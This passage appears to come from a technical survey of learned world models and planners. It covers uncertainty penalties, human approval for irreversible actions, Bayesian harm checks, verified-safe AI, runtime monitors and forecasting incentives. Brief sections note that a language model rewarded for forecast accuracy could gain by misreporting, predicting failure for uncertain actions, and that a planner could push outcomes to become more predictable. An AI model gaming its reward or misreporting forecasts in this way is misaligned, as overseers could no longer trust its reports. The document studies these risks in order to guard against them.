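If all five models give a third plan a value of 20 because they share an error, their standard deviation is zero, so the plan keeps its full score whatever $k$ is. This may be why penalising disagreement helped Tian and colleagues' planner less on the door task than correcting the mislabelled training data did. All five predictors had presumably learned the same error.

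### Charging for uncertain steps

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained policies from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything in the environment. They subtracted a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the world model's error when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, no policy can have a higher value in the penalised model than in reality. This holds even for a policy that an optimiser selected for its high score.

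The theory requires a severe penalty, though. If the largest reward per step is 1 and $u$ is the share of probability that the model misplaces, λ has to be γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for a discount γ of 0.99. A 1% error then takes 0.99 points from a step, nearly all the reward it could earn. Yu, Thomas and colleagues therefore set λ by hand. For $u$, they used the largest spread among the bell curves that their models predicted. They say this choice has no theoretical guarantee, so the theorem's protection doesn't extend to the practical method.

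The penalty still helped on 11 of 12 datasets of simulated running, walking and hopping. The exception was a one-legged hopper whose recordings came partly from an expert. The policy scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while imitating the recordings scored 111.9. Scores without the penalty varied widely between training runs, but imitation did far better than either policy, so a penalty can evidently steer a policy away from good behaviour that the data contain. On another task, a simulated cheetah had to learn to jump from recordings of running. It scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it, while the best recorded run scored 1,809.

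*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines this penalty with a standard training algorithm to produce policies for real robots.

### Stopping the rollout

A developer can also end a rollout as soon as it enters unfamiliar territory. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides combinations of state and action into known and unknown. A combination is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit. Any other combination sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, where it receives a large penalty forever. In practice, the method marks a combination as unknown when an ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

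Kidambi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's value in this pessimistic model can exceed its real value. The limit depends on the errors in the known region and in the predicted starting states. Avoiding the unknown region can also lower performance, and the possible loss is larger the sooner the best policy has to enter that region. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most about 1.3 points if the best policy first enters the unknown region after 500 steps. If it enters after ten steps, the loss could be as high as about 181 of the 200 points between the lowest and highest possible values. In the two-room task, a planner whose recordings never pass through the door might never reach the other room.

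Yu, Thomas and colleagues point out that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to situations the data covers. This helps when the gap in the data is narrow, but a hard stop seems safer when one wrong step could destroy the machine.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related rule and shows that the rule is equivalent to planning with a HALT state, except that halting earns zero from then on instead of a large penalty. Developers who use zero should check the sign of their rewards. If every step earns −1 and the goal is ten steps away, a plan that halts after three steps scores −3 and ranks above the plan that reaches the goal, which scores −10.

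### When agreement returns but the error remains

Penalties and halting rules based on disagreement assume that the ensemble disagrees more as the prediction gets worse. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested this assumption on latent models of the kind used in Dreamer. They trained five predictors of the next latent state and simulated 50 steps from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. They then executed the same actions in the true simulator and compared the predicted and actual positions of the robot's body.

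The predictors' disagreement started high from unfamiliar states but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar ones. The position error kept accumulating in both cases. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which imagined states drift towards those common in training, where the predictors agree. For example, a real robot might fall over while the imagined one recovers its stride. The robot also tended to be doing well in the common states, so the model overestimated rewards.

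A penalty would therefore lower the score of such a rollout for the first few steps and then have almost no effect. A strict halting rule might catch the unfamiliar start, but disagreement does not reveal the error when it grows from a familiar start. A tester can look for this problem by plotting disagreement and actual error together for every step up to the planning horizon.

Berger and colleagues present the attractor as an observation, and their evidence for it is partly visual. They studied one family of latent models, so other designs may behave differently. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't fix the problem and that the latent model may have to change.

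### Starting short rollouts from real states

A developer can keep simulations short so that errors have less time to build up, instead of trying to detect bad predictions. Michael Janner and colleagues introduced one such method, MBPO, in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). The algorithm picks a recorded real state, simulates $k$ steps from it under the current policy, and trains the policy on the result along with real data. It then repeats the process from another real state.

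*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises the theory behind choosing $k$. As $k$ grows, the part of the error bound due to the world model grows in proportion, while the part due to the policy differing from the one that collected the data shrinks. If the model is accurate enough, the best $k$ is above zero. Like the safe horizon discussed earlier, which is calculated differently, this theory favours looking less far ahead with a worse model.

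Rollouts can also be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an extreme case in which the policy optimises only the reward at the starting state. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), Frauenknecht and colleagues adapt MBPO's rollouts to where they estimate the model is reliable, instead of treating every starting state alike.

### Failing with a perfect model

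A short rollout usually relies on a learned value function to estimate the rewards after its last step. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that this can fail badly even when the world model is exact.

Training updates the value of a state $s$ from the value of the state $s'$ that follows it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

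Suppose rollouts last ten steps, and some state is exactly ten steps from the nearest recorded one. The simulated agent can reach this state only at the end of a rollout, so the state appears in the training data only as $s'$, never as $s$. Its estimated value affects the estimates for other states, but no update ever corrects it. If the network values it at 50 when its true value is zero, then with γ = 0.99 and no immediate reward, the state before it gets a value of 49.5 and the one before that about 49. Training then pushes the policy towards these states because their estimated values are high.

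Sims and colleagues replaced the learned world model in a leading penalty-based method with the exact simulator and left everything else unchanged. The score fell from 112.6 to 6.1 on the hopper with expert data, and by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. An exact model has no uncertainty, so all the penalties dropped to zero and nothing kept the value estimates low.

They conclude that the penalties worked largely by accident, because uncertain steps also tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the edge-of-reach states are. Two other results support this. The estimated values exploded even though the simulated rewards never became unusually large, and in a small test problem, correcting the values of just 0.4% of states was enough to prevent the failure.

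To address this, Sims and colleagues train several value functions and use the lowest estimate for the next state. The hopper then scored 110.1 with the learned model and 107.2 with the exact one. They acknowledge that the learned models on these benchmarks are already very accurate, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. The problem doesn't arise in a planner such as LeWorldModel's, which scores the last state by its distance from the goal rather than with a learned value function. But a developer who uses short rollouts with a learned value function should retest the whole system after improving the world model.

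### Comparing the plan with what the robot would do anyway

Many robots already have a policy that works fairly well, so the planner needs a good reason to override it. In October 2026, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, proposed the following rule for deciding when to do so:

1. Search for a good eight-step plan, using 256 candidates in each of four rounds.
2. Simulate the winning plan four more times with fresh random draws, and discard the scores from the search.
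3. Simulate the base policy's own action sequence four times from the same state.
4. Execute the plan's first action only if its average advantage is more than twice the standard deviation of the base policy's four results.

Suppose the base policy's rollouts score 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10.5 and their standard deviation is about 1.3, so a plan has to average more than about 13.1, which is two standard deviations above the mean. The robot rejects a plan that averages 12.5, even though it looks better than the base policy. The fresh simulations in step 2 reduce the optimizer's curse.

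Tran and Yu used the rule while collecting training data, then tested the resulting policy without any planning. On three delicate manipulation tasks, the policy succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 32% when the planner could always override the base policy and 8% for the base method without planning. The rule accepted 47% of the proposed plans.

They also tested the planner itself by restoring 1,800 simulator states and continuing for 50 steps from each:

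| | With the rule | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy's 1,054 failures turned into successes | 44 | 25 |
| Base policy's 746 successes turned into failures | 13 | 31 |

Without the rule, planning therefore did slightly more harm than good. But the rule is far from reliable for judging a single plan. Among the 10% of plans with the largest relative advantage, only about 42% did better than the base policy when executed, compared with 33% of all plans. Some of the rest may have tied with the base policy, and ties were not counted as doing better.

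As Tran and Yu note, the rule can't detect an error that affects all the rollouts in the same way. If a model gives one fixed prediction for each action, the base policy's rollouts would be identical and their standard deviation would be zero, so the robot would accept any plan with a positive advantage. Such a model needs another measure of uncertainty, perhaps its real errors in earlier tests.

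### Steps that replanning can't undo

Replanning gives the robot another chance to notice that something has gone wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops monitors that watch for inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress during execution, without needing examples of past failures. If a gripper misses a cup, such a monitor could stop the robot so that it can try again, but a new plan won't help once the robot has knocked the cup off the table.

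Frequent replanning can make an irreversible mistake more likely. If each new search has an independent 1% chance of making one, the chance of at least one in 50 searches is about 39%.

Developers can therefore require stronger evidence for irreversible steps. Let $p$ be the chance that an action fails, $L$ the cost of the failure, and $c$ the cost of having a person check. If the person would always catch the failure, checking is worthwhile when

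$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose a check costs £5. If a failure costs £20 because the robot has to start again, checking is worthwhile only when the probability of failure, $p$, is above 25%. If a failure costs £50,000 because a company loses its customer archive, the threshold is 0.01%. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is that low, so it is usually simpler to have a person approve every such action.

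The list of irreversible actions should come from outside the world model. Otherwise, the server agent that wrongly predicts deleted files will remain for 30 days would classify deletion as reversible.

### Choosing when to ask a person

For ordinary steps, a tester can set the threshold from data. The tester runs the planner on many problems, records a warning signal such as ensemble disagreement for each selected plan, and executes the plan in a trusted environment. Sorting the plans from least to most uncertain then shows how the failure rate changes with the share that the system accepts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 plans:

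| Share accepted | Failures among accepted plans | Failure rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% | 13.8% |
| 80% | 48 of 800 | 6% | 7.6% |
| 60% | 18 of 600 | 3% | 4.4% |
| 40% | 6 of 400 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 2 of 200 | 1% | 3.1% |

If the developer can tolerate a 5% failure rate, the system can act on the 60% of plans with the least disagreement and refer the other 40% to a person. The last row has the lowest measured failure rate but a higher upper limit than the row above it, so 200 plans are too few to show that the stricter threshold is better.

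If the signal is useless, the failure rate among accepted plans stays near 12% however few the system accepts. Predicted cost is a poor choice for this reason, but the tester could try Hansen and Wang's hallucination signals.

The tester should confirm the chosen threshold on new problems, because picking the best-looking row can make the failure rate look too low. A stronger search or a different mix of tasks requires a new table. The tester should also count how many plans a person would be asked to review. In this example, a person would have to review 400 plans to catch at most 102 failures, and might start approving them without much thought.

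### Letting any plausible hypothesis block an action

A failure rate averaged over many plans is weak evidence of how likely one unusual plan is to fail. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter check for each action. The system keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and updates the probability of each one as data arrive. It allows an action only if harm is improbable under every hypothesis that is still plausible.

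Let $D$ be the data so far, $w$ the probability that the system gave the true hypothesis at the start, and δ the risk that the guarantee fails. A simplified form of one of their results is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{truth}) \;\leq\; \max_{h:\; P(h \mid D)\, \geq\, \delta w} P(\text{harm} \mid h)$$

The right-hand side is the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis $h$ whose current probability is at least δ$w$. The true hypothesis loses probability only when the data happen to favour its rivals, and the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. So the true hypothesis is almost certainly among those that can block the action.

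Suppose the server agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the server keeps deleted files, or it erases them at once. After some evidence, the second has a probability of 3%. Deleting the archive has a 0.1% chance of harm under the first hypothesis and a 100% chance under the second, or about 3.1% on average. A planner that accepts an average risk of 5% would delete the archive. With δ = 5%, the cut-off is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. The second hypothesis is above it, so it can still block the deletion. If the agent checks the server's settings and the probability of the second hypothesis drops to 0.1%, the agent can delete the archive.

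This guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The true hypothesis must be on the list, the system must have a lower limit on $w$ and calculate the probabilities correctly, and someone must define harm. A five-model ensemble is a very rough version of the same idea, and when all five models share an error, the true hypothesis isn't on the list.

The rule can also be too cautious. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and δ = 5%, any hypothesis with a probability of at least one in 20,000 can block an action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, along with calculating the probabilities and finding the most worrying hypothesis in a large set. The limit also applies to each action separately, so if the system accepts a 0.1% risk 1,000 times, the chance of at least one harmful result could reach 63%.

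In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build what he calls Scientist AI. The system would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

### Proving that a plan is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious approach that needs a world model, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The proof might show that a controller has at most a 0.01% chance of breaking the safety rule, provided the world behaves as the model describes.

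Someone still has to validate the world model, because a proof that staff can restore the deleted archive is worthless if it assumes the wrong retention period. Even small errors can matter. If the model misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, the real chance of breaking the rule over 100 steps could be nearly 10%, even if the proven limit is 0.01%. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that developers are unlikely to get models and measurements of the physical world detailed enough for strong proofs.

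Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model matters, but they reply that it doesn't have to describe everything exactly. It can leave uncertain quantities unspecified, as long as the proof holds for every value those quantities might take. They also want models that people can inspect, which is hard with a large neural network.

This reply works well for the server. If the model allows any retention period from zero to 30 days, the proof fails and the developer learns that the agent has to check the setting first. But someone has to realise that the retention period is uncertain. If the range of possibilities is very wide, the verifier may also fail to prove that any useful plan is safe. The approach therefore seems most promising for narrow tasks with well-understood rules.

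ARIA, a British government research agency, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme's plans include monitoring the system during use and switching to a simpler backup controller if the world departs from the model's assumptions. This reduces dependence on the original model, provided the monitor detects the departure in time and the backup can still prevent harm.

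Robotics researchers have also built less formal safety filters that use a learned model's predictions to decide which actions to block. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 filter by Junwon Seo and colleagues as one that treats disagreement among latent predictors as a sign of unreliable predictions. A developer should test such a filter on long rollouts before relying on it, because disagreement can fall while the real error grows.

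## Learning from outcomes when only the chosen action is observed

The real results of a deployed planner's actions are better evidence than most tests can provide. But the planner uses its forecasts to choose those actions. If it forecasts that an action will go badly, it rejects the action, and nobody finds out whether the forecast was right.

### A good supplier that gets no orders

Suppose a planner chooses between two suppliers. Supplier A delivers on time 70% of the time, and supplier B 80%. The planner has a good estimate for A, but it has ordered from B only four times and two of those orders came late, so it estimates B's on-time rate at 50%. (A supplier as reliable as B would be late on at least two of four orders 18% of the time.) From then on, the planner orders only from A.

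The planner correctly predicted that 70% of the next 1,000 orders would arrive on time. But about 100 more were late than would have been with B, and this loss will continue indefinitely because further orders from A provide no information about B.

Now suppose the planner picks 5% of its orders at random and sends them to B:

| | Orders | Forecast | Arrived on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without trials | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
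| B, without trials | 0 | 50% | unknown |
| A, with trials | 950 | 70% | 70% |
| B, with trials | 50 | 50% | 80% |

The standard error for B is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 6 percentage points. A result of 80% is therefore strong evidence against the old estimate of 50%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%, so the result doesn't quite establish that B is better than A. The planner should give B more orders before switching completely. There is also a 6% chance that bad luck in the 50 trials would again put B no higher than A.

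### Which errors correct themselves

Economists call this kind of trap a self-confirming equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine defined it for games with several players in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993). Each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. But their beliefs about what would follow a move nobody makes can be wrong, and nothing they observe will contradict them.

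Fudenberg and Levine (2009) point out in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* that a government that wrongly believes a bad policy is good will try it and see it fail, so the false belief doesn't last. But if the government wrongly believes a good policy is bad, it never tries the policy and gets no new data. In the same way, a planner executes the plans it overrates and can learn from the poor results, but it doesn't test the plans it underrates.

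They also simulated how long such errors last. A decision-maker had an old option, equivalent to a 50% chance of success, and a new one whose success rate it had to learn. It chose optimally, accounting for the information gained by trying the new option. The table shows the share of time it spent on the better option, with later decisions weighted less.

| True success rate of the new option | First estimate | Discount 0.5 | Discount 0.9 |
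|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 51% |
| 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 39% |
| 25% | 75% | 6% | 48% |

In the first two rows, the decision-maker underrated the new option. With a discount of 0.5, it gave little weight to the future and never tried that option. With a discount of 0.9, it tried the option when its first estimate was 40% but not when it was 25%, even though the new option was much better in the 25% case. An optimal learner can therefore keep a false belief forever, because it expects to lose more from a trial than it would gain.

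Fudenberg and Levine expect these traps to be rarer where small variations happen anyway, as with a firm's prices. A robot that varies its grip slightly on each attempt will probably find a better grip nearby, but it won't learn about a different route through the building.

### When trying both options isn't enough

Trials solve the supplier problem because the planner can represent the truth that B succeeds 80% of the time. Some models can't represent the truth, whatever data they receive. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes where a learner with such a model ends up if its behaviour settles down. The learner takes the actions that are best given its beliefs. Of the beliefs its model allows, it holds those that best fit the results of these actions. These beliefs can stay wrong "even if there is persistent experimentation".

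Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, describe a seller who can charge 2 or 10. On average, the seller sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, 42 and 4, are outside these ranges.

If the seller always charges 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3. This predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price, compared with 68 now, so the seller raises the price. If the seller always charges 10, the best fit predicts a revenue of 54 to 60 at the low price, compared with 20 now, so the seller lowers it again. The seller can't settle on either price. If the share of time at each price settles down, the seller charges 10 one time in 36 and holds these beliefs:

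| Price | True sales | Predicted sales | True revenue | Predicted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 33.3 | 68 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7 | 20 | 66.7 |

The seller keeps trying both prices and still believes that they earn the same. This mistake costs only about 2% of revenue here, because the seller rarely charges 10. The seller never considers that the model might be wrong, so someone else has to compare forecasts with results separately for each price. That comparison would soon show that the high price sells far fewer units than predicted.

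*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the theory to sequences of decisions in which each action affects the next situation, as it does for a planner.

### Forecasters who gain by misreporting

The forecasting errors discussed so far were honest, but a forecaster who is paid for accuracy can also profit from lying, because nobody observes the outcomes of the actions that weren't chosen. Economists have studied this problem in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each possible action and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose an action.

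Suppose an expert knows that project X has a 60% chance of success and project Y a 10% chance. The decision-maker will pick the project with the higher forecast and pay the expert according to the Brier score, where lower is better.

- If the expert is honest, the decision-maker picks X. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.
- If the expert reports 5% for X and 10% for Y, the decision-maker picks Y. The expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

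The expert does better by lying, because Y's failure is easier to predict than X's result. Nobody discovers the lie, since nobody starts X.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that when the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest forecast, symmetric scoring rules, including the Brier score, cannot give a single expert good incentives. They constructed an asymmetric rule that works for a single expert, but found that in a market with several traders, a trader can always gain by exaggerating.

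In 2011, Yiling Chen and colleagues showed that random choice can restore honesty. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, set out the argument. The decision-maker gives every action $j$ some probability $\phi_j$ of being the one taken, and divides the score by that probability. The expected total is then

$$\sum_j \phi_j \times \frac{1}{\phi_j}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}_j] = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[\text{score}_j]$$

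The probabilities cancel out, so the expert can't gain by influencing the choice. In the example, honest reports give an expected total score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever project the decision-maker favours. Reporting 5% for X raises its expected score to 0.54 and the total to 0.63. Lower scores are better, so the lie no longer helps the expert.

Under this remedy, if Y has a 5% probability of being chosen, the decision-maker must actually start it one time in 20, despite expecting it to fail. The score is then multiplied by 20, so payments vary a lot. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes mechanisms that avoid deliberately choosing worse actions, and *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) offers a counterpoint, in the case of small loans, to the requirement to sometimes choose them.

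Ordinary training on a fixed log shouldn't teach a world model to misreport, because its forecasts can't change which actions are in the log. The risk is greater if developers reward a language model for accurate forecasts about actions that it then chooses, because predicting failure for anything uncertain would raise its reward. The weighted scores are one possible remedy. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used them to train agents in a simulated market.

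### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome of the action taken. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

They call a model performatively stable if no other model would fit better the data that result from using it:

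$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(Z;\theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for a model's settings, $D(\theta)$ is the data that arise when people act on that model, and ℓ is the prediction error. Retraining a stable model on $D(\theta)$ leaves it unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces".

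A stable prediction can still lead to a bad outcome. Suppose a group of borrowers defaults 5% of the time at a low interest rate and 15% at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate if it predicts a default rate above 10%. If it predicts 5%, it charges the low rate and 5% default, and if it predicts 15%, it charges the high rate and 15% default. Both predictions are stable and perfectly calibrated, but three times as many borrowers default under the second. A bank that starts with the second prediction can keep retraining on its own records and never discover the first.

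Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the error function is well behaved and small changes to the model change the data only a little. Under similar conditions, every stable model is close to the one with the lowest prediction error. The bank doesn't meet these conditions, because a tiny change in its forecast near 10% switches the interest rate. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where, without such conditions, methods for finding stable models end at the model with the highest error.

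Even the model with the lowest error may be undesirable. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, raising the forecast for an event makes the event slightly more likely. With the settings μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model forecasts 64% for one group of cases, and the event happens 64% of the time. The model with the lowest squared error forecasts 75%, and the event happens 67.5% of the time. That forecast is too high, but it moves the event's probability further from 50%, the point at which outcomes are hardest to predict. Rewarding a planner for accuracy can therefore lead it to make outcomes more predictable, which may not be what its users want.

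### Data collection by learned world models

A learned world model may be trained on data collected by a policy that was itself trained on the model's earlier imagined rollouts. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, argue that this can create a vicious cycle in which unrealistic rollouts lead the agent to uninformative places, the data it collects there don't correct the model, and the next rollouts are no better.

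To break the cycle, they added five small predictors to DreamerV3, a recent Dreamer system. The agent earned a bonus for going where the predictors disagreed, and it filtered out imagined rollouts in which at least a quarter of the steps had unusually high disagreement. On a motorway task in the CARLA driving simulator, the new agent earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3. The bonus and the filter each helped on their own, and a plot of the situations visited showed that the new agent covered a wider range.

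These results fit the explanation but don't test it directly, because Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the original model's errors persisted in the situations its agent avoided. A tester could check this by saving some of those situations and measuring the model's prediction error on them after every round of training.

The new agent's crash intensity was also worse, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. It drove further, 502 metres compared with 391, so if crash intensity is summed over an episode, the two agents were about equal per metre. Either way, better exploration didn't make the driving safer. A bonus for disagreement among the predictors would also miss errors they all share.

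### Writing the forecast down before acting

To learn from deployment, a developer needs a record of what the planner expected before it saw the result. A forecast written afterwards is poor evidence, particularly from a language model that already has the result in its context. A useful log entry contains:

- the situation and the version of the model
- the main candidate plans, with the forecast for each
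- the plan selected, and the probability with which the system selected it
- the predicted and actual result of every step

Recording each action's selection probability allows off-policy evaluation later, though not for actions that had no chance of selection. Recording the result of each step also helps locate errors. Suppose the planner predicts that a supplier will ship an order on day 3 and that it will arrive on day 7. If the order ships on day 6 and a fast courier still delivers it on day 7, the final forecast was right, but the planner was wrong about when the supplier would ship and may miss a deadline when the courier is slower.

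A developer can use such a log to check whether forecasts for executed actions are calibrated, whether they get worse when conditions change, and how much the planner overrates the plans it selects. If those plans fall 8 points short of their forecasts on average, the developer shouldn't subtract 8 points from every forecast, because the optimizer's curse inflates the forecasts of selected plans in particular. Forecasts for rejected plans may be about right or too low.

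Nobody can tell from the log whether B would have been the better supplier, or whether the bank's borrowers would have repaid at a lower rate. If uncertain plans go to a person for approval, the log will also lack results for the plans that person rejects. More entries of the same kind won't fill these gaps, so somebody has to try the other action.

### Experimenting where failure is cheap

In the supplier example, suppose a late delivery costs £20. If B is as bad as the planner predicts, 50 trials cause about ten extra late deliveries, which cost £200. If B delivers 80% of orders on time, switching saves about £2,000 on every 1,000 later orders. The trials are worthwhile even if there is only a 10% chance that B is that good.

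The proportions would be the same if a late delivery cost £50,000, but a £500,000 loss might put a firm out of business before it could benefit. A late delivery may also harm other people, for example if it contains medicine. Random trials are therefore best limited to actions whose failures are small and reversible.

The trials should also go where the evidence is weak. B's estimate of 50% came from four orders, so its standard error was 25 points. With 400 orders, it would have been 2.5 points, and more trials would have been a waste. Spreading 50 trials over 299 rejected plans would leave most of them untried, so it makes more sense to test a few plans that differ in an important assumption. Fudenberg and Levine note that experimenting remains worthwhile in the long run if conditions change from time to time.

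When failure could do serious damage, a developer can test rejected actions on a copy or in a trusted simulator. Suppose the server agent rejects compressing the customer archive because it predicts that compression will corrupt the files. The developer can test this on a duplicate in a few minutes, without risking the only copy. If the action works there, the developer can try it on one unimportant server and then on more, with a person ready to stop it.

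Small trials can mislead when the result depends on how many others make the same change. Fudenberg and Levine describe two countries that grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. If one stops, the investor moves everything to the other, so the trial appears to fail badly. If both stopped, the investor would stay and total welfare would rise. Similarly, one delivery robot that starts giving way at crossings may only lose time to the others, while a whole fleet that does so might move faster. A simulation of the whole fleet could test this before anyone changes the real robots.
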